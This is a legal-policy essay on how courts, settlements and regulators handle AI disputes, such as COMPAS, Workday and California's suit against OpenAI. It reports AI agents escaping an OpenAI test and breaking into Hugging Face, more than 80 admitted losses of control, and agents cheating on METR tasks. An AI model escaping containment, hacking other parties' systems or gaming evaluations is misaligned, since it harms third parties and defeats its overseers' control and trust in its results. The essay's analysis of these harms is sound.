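Fewer rulings may not always be bad. The first person to sue over a new technology may have weak evidence or an unsympathetic story, and a defeat on appeal makes it harder for later plaintiffs to win. A settlement pays that person and leaves the question open for a better case.

*Loomis* supports this argument. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, contends that the court failed to protect defendants' rights. Northpointe's parent company, equivant, presented the outcome as an endorsement. In a notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it announced that the state "can continue to use COMPAS", although it also quoted the court's condition that judges use the program properly. The leading ruling on COMPAS thus came from the case of a defendant who knew almost nothing about the program. But if the case had ended in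 a private deal, Wisconsin's judges would not have to receive the four warnings.

Cases settle when it suits the parties, so settlement doesn't reliably remove the weak ones. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing the same claim repeatedly can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. A single claimant has only one case and usually needs the money. Claimants' groups can try the same tactic, as the fair housing centre may have done when it sought to withdraw from the CoreLogic appeal, but companies have more chances to use it. Over time, settlement is therefore more likely to prevent precedents that are unfavourable to companies than precedents that are bad for the public.

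Legislators can also correct a bad public ruling more easily than a problem hidden by a confidential settlement. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a woman had waited too long to challenge years of unequal pay. Members of Congress could read the decision and see which rule had defeated her, and they changed the law in 2009.

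## Can case-by-case law keep pace with AI capabilities?

Even disputes that avoid settlement and arbitration can take years to produce a ruling, and developers may release several stronger models in the meantime. By the time a court decides whether a system was unlawful, hardly anyone may be using it. This delay is a serious problem for rulings about the system itself, but much less so for rulings about what its makers and users owe other people.

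### How long a ruling takes

The length of a typical federal lawsuit is a poor guide to how long courts take to make law. In the year to June 2026, the median civil case lasted 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, but most cases end without a trial, often because the parties settle or the plaintiff drops the case.

Civil cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there, and that median has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022. According to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that closed in the year to September 2025 ended during a trial, about four in a thousand. Even in the fastest courts, the median time to trial is 16.4 months (the federal court in southern Florida) and 17.9 months (the one in eastern Virginia), according to Tata (2026), *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel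 Them*.

An appeal adds about a year. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* lists a median of 11.5 months from the notice of appeal to the decision in civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions. The median time from the start of the original lawsuit to the appeal decision was 30.4 months, which is shorter than the usual wait for a trial, probably because many appeals concern cases that a judge ended early.

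The CoreLogic case took far longer. Carmen Arroyo sued in April 2018, and the trial court ruled in July 2023. The Second Circuit decided *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) in February, almost 94 months after the lawsuit began and nearly ten years after the landlord turned her son down. Fifteen of those months passed between the oral argument and the decision, compared with a median of 1.2 months in that court's civil appeals. CoreLogic is an extreme example, but the cases that make precedents are those that raise new questions, and they tend to be slow.

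Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. By November 2026, no court had decided whether the company's software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin is due to hear arguments on March 9, 2027, but only about whether applicants can sue as a group, Bot Mutiny reports. A trial and any appeal would come after that. Part of the difficulty is the evidence. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The age claim covers applications made since September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed, so a jury may have to judge software from several generations of AI.

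### How fast the models improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time, called the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically finish such tasks several times faster.

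When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) has since moved to a larger set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current estimate for models released after 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, or about 4.2 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

METR's current tasks can no longer measure the best models well. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Agents also inflate some results by cheating. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes to be illegitimate.

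Progress may be speeding up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks at the company and relied partly on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but at only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a judge who wanted to know how fast the technology is moving would have to take much of this on trust.

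The research institute Epoch AI also found that AI progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Many lawsuits concern behaviour of this kind, such as a chatbot's conversation with a distressed teenager, which is harder to grade automatically than code.

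### A worked example

If a capability measure doubles every d months and a court takes T months to rule, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(T/d) by the time of the ruling. With METR's original doubling time of seven months and a 36-month case, a little longer than the usual wait for a trial, the factor is 2^(36/7), or about 35. If the best agents could do one-hour tasks when the lawsuit began, the best agents could do 35-hour tasks when it ended.

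With the newer doubling time of 4.24 months, the factor after three years is about 360. The ends of METR's confidence interval give roughly 120 and 1,500, so a modest uncertainty about the doubling time leads to a large uncertainty about the factor. The example also assumes that the trend continues and that the measure is still meaningful at such lengths. METR's warning about 16 hours casts doubt on the second assumption.

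Some decisions arrive much sooner than a verdict:

| Decision | Months after filing | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*: claims against the chatbot developer may proceed | 7 | 2 times | 3 times |
| *Mobley*: agent theory may proceed | 17 | 5 times | 16 times |
| Median federal civil trial | 33.7 | 28 times | 250 times |

The trial court ruled quickly in *Garcia*, but trial court rulings do not bind other judges. Appeals courts can issue binding rulings, but these usually come after the models in the case are obsolete.

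### Which rulings go out of date

A rule about who owes a duty to whom may need no revision as models improve, so the 35-fold increase in their strength does not mean the law is 35 times further behind. Judge Lin's agent theory depends on whether a vendor does part of an employer's job, so it will cover more vendors as software takes over more of that job. A company that lies about its product's accuracy commits the same deception whether the real error rate is 20% or 2%.

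*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such rules to last. People choose what a machine-learning system should optimise, select its training data, and decide where to use the system and whether to monitor it. Courts can trace those choices and divide responsibility among the people who made them, however capable the system is. Hilbert thinks this approach is enough for most cases and that American courts are already converging on it. But Hilbert overstates the evidence for convergence by describing the *Mobley* court as having held a company liable, when the judge has only let the claims proceed.

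Plaintiffs may also find it harder to show which person's choice caused a particular harm if AI systems make more of the decisions in carrying out people's goals. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, where staff still set the goals.

Rulings that rest on facts about the technology are more likely to become outdated. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim in 2025. Jamison and Chelle note that the court emphasised the context, the disclaimers and the lack of actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility). A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes gives readers good reason to doubt it while those mistakes are common. If people come to trust chatbots because they are usually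 right, another court could find that a reader would take the same false statement as fact despite the disclaimer. *Walters* would then be a weak precedent even if no court had overruled it.

The Second Circuit's reading of the Fair Housing Act in the CoreLogic case should outlast CrimSAFE, the software at issue, but the court's conclusion on causation depends on how CrimSAFE worked in 2016. A case about a program that weighed applicants by its own method would need a new trial on the facts, which could take several more years.

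### Invented citations, a rule that spread quickly

Courts reacted much faster when AI caused trouble in their own proceedings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and on March 1, 2023, his lawyers filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had made up. On June 22, a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Under the formula above, model capability less than doubled between the filing and the fine.

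*Mata* is among the earliest entries in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, records court decisions about parties who relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations. The total has grown very quickly:

| When | Decisions recorded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129, in 12 countries | The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* |
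| December 2025 | 712, about 90% of them from that year | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the United States | Vaquill, a legal software company |

The count tripled in the last nine or ten months of that period, doubling about every six months. Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting, since Charlotin asks readers to send in missing cases. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre that analysed the American lawyers in the data, found that its sample was out of date almost immediately.

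Some of the spread can be traced through rulings that discuss *Mata*. In December 2023 a British tax tribunal found that a taxpayer without a lawyer had cited nine non-existent decisions, and it discussed *Mata* in its ruling. In 2025 the High Court in London included *Mata* in a survey of foreign cases when it warned lawyers that they could face contempt proceedings. But most of the other courts did not need the New York ruling, because their own rules already forbade the conduct.

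Courts have dealt quickly with fake citations generated by AI mainly because lawyers' existing duties already covered them. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing, and lawyers elsewhere have a similar duty not to mislead the court. Judges therefore did not have to decide whether a chatbot was a product or an agent. The breach is also easy to prove without experts, source code or statistics about other people, because anyone can search for a case and discover that it does not exist.

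Courts usually have to wait for someone to sue, as Canon and Baum noted. Here the judge who receives the brief is also the one wronged by it, and can punish the wrong without a separate lawsuit. The applicants suing Workday, by contrast, have to establish that a vendor is liable, while the vendor and hundreds of employers hold the evidence.

Lawyers' duty to read the cases they cite has also stayed the same through several generations of chatbot, and it still applies to those who use better tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that look up real sources still made errors 17% to 33% of the time. The Fifth Circuit proposed a special certification about generative AI in 2023 and dropped the idea the following year. In 2026, Florida instead amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities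 they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording doesn't mention any technology, so it should still work as AI changes.

Courts set precedent quickly, but hundreds of lawyers and litigants have still filed invented citations since *Mata* became famous. They may be a tiny and shrinking share of the people who use AI to write legal documents, but that share can't be calculated from the database because it doesn't count careful users.

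### Waiting for cases or regulating in advance

Jamison and Chelle give the usual argument for common law, which is that judges decide one dispute at a time, so the rules can change with the technology and nobody has to predict how AI will develop. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the Second Circuit still found the owners at fault because radios had become cheap and reliable. The existing duty to run a seaworthy boat had come to include carrying a working radio, without any new legislation.

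The same flexibility could help with AI. Under a negligence standard, a developer that skips a safety test in 2026 can be careless even though the test did not exist in 2023. A statute listing the tests of 2023 would not cover the new test until legislators amended it.

But Jamison and Chelle list several drawbacks of case-by-case law: litigation is slow and expensive, the people in each dispute bear the burden of making rules for everyone, and businesses face a patchwork of rulings. Courts also generally act after the harm is done. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 of its 900 million users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, and many of these people would have been ill anyway. But if even a small fraction became worse because of the product's design, a ruling three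 years later would come too late for many of them.

Legislation can be almost as slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and under its later plan for a delay, the main duties for high-risk systems would start as late as December 2027. That is 80 months, slightly less than the CoreLogic case took. Colorado repealed its first AI act before it took effect. But once a statute takes effect, it covers every company at once, while the CoreLogic ruling decided one family's claim.

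In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works better when a company understands its risks better than a regulator could, because the threat of damages gives the company a reason to act on what it knows. AI developers do have this greater knowledge of their risks, and METR could see their internal data only by working inside one of them. Regulation works better when victims are unlikely to sue or the company could not pay for the harm.

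Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. If it considered only that liability, it would spend at most $500 million to remove a risk that is worth spending up to $10 billion to remove.

The largest companies can pay for a great deal of harm, as Meta's settlement with the states showed, so limits on what a company can pay matter little for most of the harms in today's lawsuits. They matter much more for rare disasters, which also leave courts with no earlier cases to learn from. Case-by-case law therefore seems reasonably suited to biased screening tools and misleading advertising, if people can get the evidence, and badly suited to harms that nobody could compensate.

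### Ways to get rulings sooner

A person who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. In federal court, they generally have to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money could not repair. The Idaho residents whose care budgets the state had cut got such an order. The losing side can usually appeal at once, which can produce precedent sooner. The Ninth Circuit ruled on Idaho's notices a year before the trial judge ruled on the formula itself. Workday's case has no injunction, so the company needed special permission for an early appeal and did not get it.

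Injunctions help less when the harm is in the past or the evidence is secret. A rejected job applicant usually wants money for a lost opportunity, and someone who hasn't yet seen how the software works will struggle to show that they are likely to win.

Another approach is to decide one test case quickly for everyone. In June 2020 Britain's financial regulator asked the High Court whether common insurance policies covered businesses that had closed because of the pandemic. Eight insurers took part, and the two sides agreed on the facts. The High Court ruled in September, and the case then skipped the Court of Appeal and went to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in January 2021. The process took about seven months and could affect some 370,000 policyholders. The CoreLogic case took more than thirteen times as long to reach a lower level of court.

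That case was mostly about the meaning of written contracts, and a dispute over whether a model discriminates would need far more evidence. But some questions about AI, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product, need almost as little evidence as that case did. American federal courts can't copy the British procedure exactly, since the Constitution limits them to real disputes between opposing parties, but they can send a question of state law to the state's highest court. The Ninth Circuit did this in *Raines*, a case Judge Lin later relied on, and California's Supreme Court answered about 17 months after the Ninth Circuit asked. California accepts such questions only from appellate courts, however, so a trial judge with a chatbot case could not ask directly.

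Injured people could be compensated faster even if courts don't set precedents faster. Hilbert lists the lack of remedies that keep pace with the technology as one of four gaps in existing law, and looks to environmental, vaccine and financial regulation for models. Under the vaccine law that Congress passed in 1986, injured people claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. A similar fund could spare families the hardest arguments about causation in the chatbot cases. But the list of injuries would be difficult to write because depression and suicide have many causes, and a fund that pays regardless of fault also gives developers less reason to be careful unless the tax rises with the harm.

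Prior approval goes furthest because it puts the decision before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of new drugs to show that they are safe and effective, and aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months of accepting it. With a doubling time of 4.24 months, AI capability would grow about fivefold during a ten-month review. Customers waiting for a better model would bear the delay, instead of people injured by an untested one. Whether that is a good trade may depend on the risk.

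Unlike most drugs, AI models also change after their release. The FDA has faced this problem with AI in medical devices. Since 2022 it has had the power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can make those changes without applying again. The agency can do this because a device has a stated purpose to test it against. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a regulator would have to choose which dangers to test for.

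Regulatory approval can also block the lawsuits that would reveal a regulator's mistakes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device preempted state-law claims that its design was defective. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the FDA had approved. The rulings differed largely because Congress had written an express preemption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. A law that required approval for AI models would need to specify whether approval preempts such lawsuits, or courts would spend years deciding.

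## Which precedents are most likely to shape rules for advanced AI

Congress has not passed a law requiring approval for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that run on them. The first rules are more likely to come from current lawsuits and from two actions the US government took against Anthropic in 2026. Any ranking of these disputes is a judgment, because most are less than a year old and a single appeal could change the standing of any of them.

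### Five criteria and nine candidates

Five things largely determine whether other courts, regulators and companies will build on a decision about advanced AI:

- The court's authority. Appellate rulings count for most.
- The legal ground. A statute or the common law is a safer basis than an agency's guidance.
- The fit of the facts. A ruling on software that scores job applicants may not help much with a model that can write code, use a browser and hold a conversation.
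- The remedy. A developer can treat damages as a business cost, but an order about training or testing changes the models themselves.
- A decision on the merits. A case that settles leaves the legal question open.

| Candidate | Authority | Legal ground | Fit with advanced AI | Power to change how models are built | Chance of a decision on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *California v. OpenAI* | Medium: state trial court, appeals possible | Medium: old laws, new use | Strong: agents in testing | Strong: injunction on testing | Medium: may settle |
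| Other state suits over safety claims | Medium: each binds one state at most | Strong: ordinary deception law | Strong: all developers make such claims | Medium: may only change the wording | Medium: many suits, one likely settlement |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Strong: federal appeals court | Strong: hacking statutes | Strong: a working agent | Weak: concerns access to websites | Medium: only a preliminary ruling so far |
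| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Strong: federal appeals court | Medium: procurement law only | Strong: a general-purpose model | Medium: affects contract terms | Strong: already decided, rehearing sought |
| June 2026 export-control action | Weak: no court involved | Medium: a statute, untested here | Strong: the newest models | Strong: can stop a release | Weak: restored in 19 days |
| Chatbot design cases | Medium: California appeals possible | Strong: state common law | Medium: chatbots more than agents | Medium: mostly damages | Medium: many cases, some may reach trial |
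| *Mobley v. Workday* | Medium: trial court, appeal possible | Strong: statute and common law | Medium: AI that does a specific job | Weak: one product's settings | Medium: evidence well advanced |
| FTC model deletion | Weak: consent orders | Weak: no court has tested the power | Weak: vast mixed training data | Strong: destroys the model | Weak: nearly always settles |
| Nonprofits' suit to halt development | Medium: state trial court, appeals possible | Weak: few laws forbid the conduct | Strong: frontier development itself | Strong: a freeze | Weak: likely to end early |

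Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one weakness can cancel several strengths. The nonprofits want the most drastic remedy but will probably never get a ruling on whether they deserve it. California's suit seems most likely to change how developers test their models. The two federal appeals rulings have more authority today, but neither requires a developer to build anything differently.

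### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an incident in July in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by falsely assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments with close monitoring. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, the traditional term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

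Both laws are much older than AI. California has had a statute on frontier developers since 2025, but its duty to report a loss of control applies mostly when someone dies or is injured. Product liability would also fit badly, because the models were experimental and OpenAI had not yet sold them. Nuisance law covers what a business does on its own premises, so it suits a case about testing.

Bonta mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. According to the state, OpenAI knew its models could find new security holes, removed their safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test. The state doesn't have to prove what the agents intended, because it blames decisions that people made beforehand, and Hilbert thinks courts can trace that kind of responsibility.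 The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That number matters because a public nuisance has to affect the community, and a single break-in looks like a wrong against one company.

In its first response, a press statement, OpenAI complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This would be a weak defence in court. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost even though most other tugs also lacked radios. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access. That is a better argument, at least against an injunction, because a judge has less reason to order changes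 that a company has already made.

OpenAI will probably also argue that nuisance law doesn't extend this far. Oklahoma's supreme court accepted a similar argument about opioids, but California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. They eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Bonta would need to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge, and the state says the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

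*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the remedies the state wants: an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost. The size of the fines depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control is one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million Californians who relied on a misleading safety claim counts as one.

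The injunction matters more to other developers. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test machines, monitor every training run and report escapes to the state. Such an order would have effects well beyond California. A settlement could contain the same terms, and OpenAI has previously reached an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, over its conversion to a for-profit company. Other attorneys general could copy the terms, but a settlement would not establish whether unsafe testing is a nuisance.

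Iowa had raised the same subject a month earlier. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October suits by eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company's network. Because the count is separate, a court could rule on testing even if Iowa loses all its claims about chatbots and children. In the other states, a verdict on deception might not show whether the agents had anything to do with it. But Iowa may struggle to connect tests that OpenAI ran elsewhere to harm in Iowa. Its best link is probably that Iowans paid for ChatGPT while OpenAI was advertising its safety.

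### The nonprofits' suit to halt development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as the state's suit. Bonta's office could hardly have copied it in four days, so the suits are probably similar because they respond to the same incident. The nonprofits' suit is more firmly linked to earlier cases through its lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general who had already sued OpenAI.

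Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. Hacking is already illegal, but no statute forbids the first two practices, so much of the case depends on the argument that the companies are a public nuisance.

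The groups may at least have the right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work. The Second Circuit rejected that kind of injury in the CoreLogic case, but California's Supreme Court accepted it under the Unfair Competition Law in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

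The remedy is a much bigger obstacle. California judges can decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would draw them into complex policy that legislators should decide, as a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers clearly would. The nonprofits' evidence is also mostly about the future. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A court can use a company's own words against it, but a warning about AI in general doesn't prove that a particular model is unlawful. Executives who see their warnings quoted in lawsuits may also become less frank.

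Florida has made a narrower request, which a judge could more easily grant. In September it asked the court hearing its suit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. The pause has since ended, and OpenAI has linked the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access, so Florida's influence on the decision is uncertain.

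Developers also face legal pressure in the opposite direction. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. This claim doesn't contradict the legal theory for a court-ordered freeze, since the companies could obey a freeze without making any agreement. Together, though, the two theories make a voluntary joint pause legally risky.

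### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under computer hacking laws, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, in the judges' view, the user accesses the site through the agent.

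MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) also quotes the judges' concern that the injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place in September.

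This is probably the most authoritative American ruling on AI agents so far, but the judges were only predicting who would win. Other companies will also cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a business broke the federal hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though it had users' permission. Lawyers will argue for some time about how the two decisions fit together.

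A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* has long described computer programs in a similar way, as instruments of the people who use them, even if they malfunction in ways nobody expected. The user of a shopping agent is the customer. But OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the reasoning that helped Perplexity would count against OpenAI.

The harder case is when a customer gives an innocent instruction and the agent breaks into somebody else's server to carry it out. The hacking laws generally cover only intentional access, so the customer would probably not be liable. The developer could cite the Perplexity ruling and argue that the customer, not the developer, was using the agent. Unless the victim could prove negligence, perhaps nobody would have to pay.

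### What the government can do to a developer

Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

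In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both decisions can stand because they concern separate legal powers. The appeals ruling has more authority, but it is less secure than it looks. One judge dissented, and Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

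The majority's reasoning could affect every major developer, because all of them can influence their models through training and updates. A company that wants government work might give up some control, such as by handing over a copy of a model that it can't later change. California is suing OpenAI for having too little control over its agents. The two demands don't conflict legally, since one concerns government contracts and the other public safety, but a developer would have to satisfy both. The California ruling on retaliation is the better precedent for a company that wants to limit how its customers use a model.

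In the other action, the government went further without any court's involvement. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

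The export-control action is a weak legal precedent, but it may have changed companies' behaviour more than any of the lawsuits. The government stopped a release and allowed it again within 19 days, much less time than a court usually needs for a single motion. Such an order is hard to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. Other developers can't learn much from the example, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

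A developer could still argue that the order violated the First Amendment. A Ninth Circuit panel accepted such an argument about encryption software in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is protected speech. But people can read source code, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a trained model in the same way, so a court could reasonably reject the comparison.

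### How far the older theories carry over

The agent theory from *Mobley* would carry over to AI that a developer sells to do a specific job for an employer. If a start-up builds a recruiting product on a general-purpose model, the start-up has taken over the employer's work, but the model's developer probably has not. The developer would be closer to Workday's position if it sold its own recruiting product to employers.

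An employer can't control how such a system reaches its results, but Chang cites a comment in the *Restatement* that someone can be an agent even if the client has no right to control their professional judgment. Lawyers work for clients on these terms. The argument should become more useful as AI systems work more independently. But the theory depends on statutes that make a covered company's agents liable, and most harms caused by general-purpose models fall outside those statutes.

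Design-defect claims may fit agents better than chatbots. Florida has trouble naming a safer design for ChatGPT's conversations. A safer agent is easier to describe, such as one that can't reach the internet without permission or that asks a person before it deletes files. The free speech defence is also weaker when software enters a server than when it answers a question. California has let bystanders sue the maker of a defective product since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so the victim needn't have been the developer's customer.

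The main limit is the type of harm, because product liability usually covers injuries to people and damage to property, and many victims of a runaway agent would lose only working time and business. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for purely financial losses after a huge gas leak drove away their customers. An online shop that loses a week's sales because an agent disabled its supplier could face the same obstacle. A state attorney general seeking an injunction wouldn't face that obstacle, which is another reason to expect the states to set the early rules.

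Legal claims over deceptive safety statements would carry over to advanced AI most easily. Every leading developer publishes statements about how it tests and monitors its models, and a court can compare those statements with the company's records without deciding what a safe model is. A developer can avoid liability by promising less, but laws that require developers to publish their safety plans, such as California's 2025 statute, make this harder. Once a company has to describe its precautions, the law against deception gives it a strong reason to take them.

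Model deletion probably would not carry over to advanced AI. A general-purpose model learns from a huge mix of sources, so Wilf-Townsend's objection to the remedy would fully apply. When Anthropic settled the copyright suit over pirated books, it agreed to destroy the pirated files, not its models.

Bot Mutiny notes an Axios report that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands on October 14 for documents about safety incidents. If that investigation ends in consent orders, they seem much more likely to set rules on testing than to order a model deleted. According to the state, the fault at Hugging Face lay in how OpenAI contained its agents. Deleting a model wouldn't fix that, because the next model would need the same containment.

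### What Congress could change

ABC News reports that Democrats won back Congress in November and want to regulate AI. Three proposals were pending on December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main features | Likely effect on the cases |
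|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Courts would still have to decide what counts as careful |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Developers would probably cite approval as evidence of care |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Victims of incidents like the one at Hugging Face could rely on a federal liability rule |

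None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the suits by California, Iowa and the other states could continue. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). For the pending cases, whether a final law overrides state laws may matter more than anything else in it.

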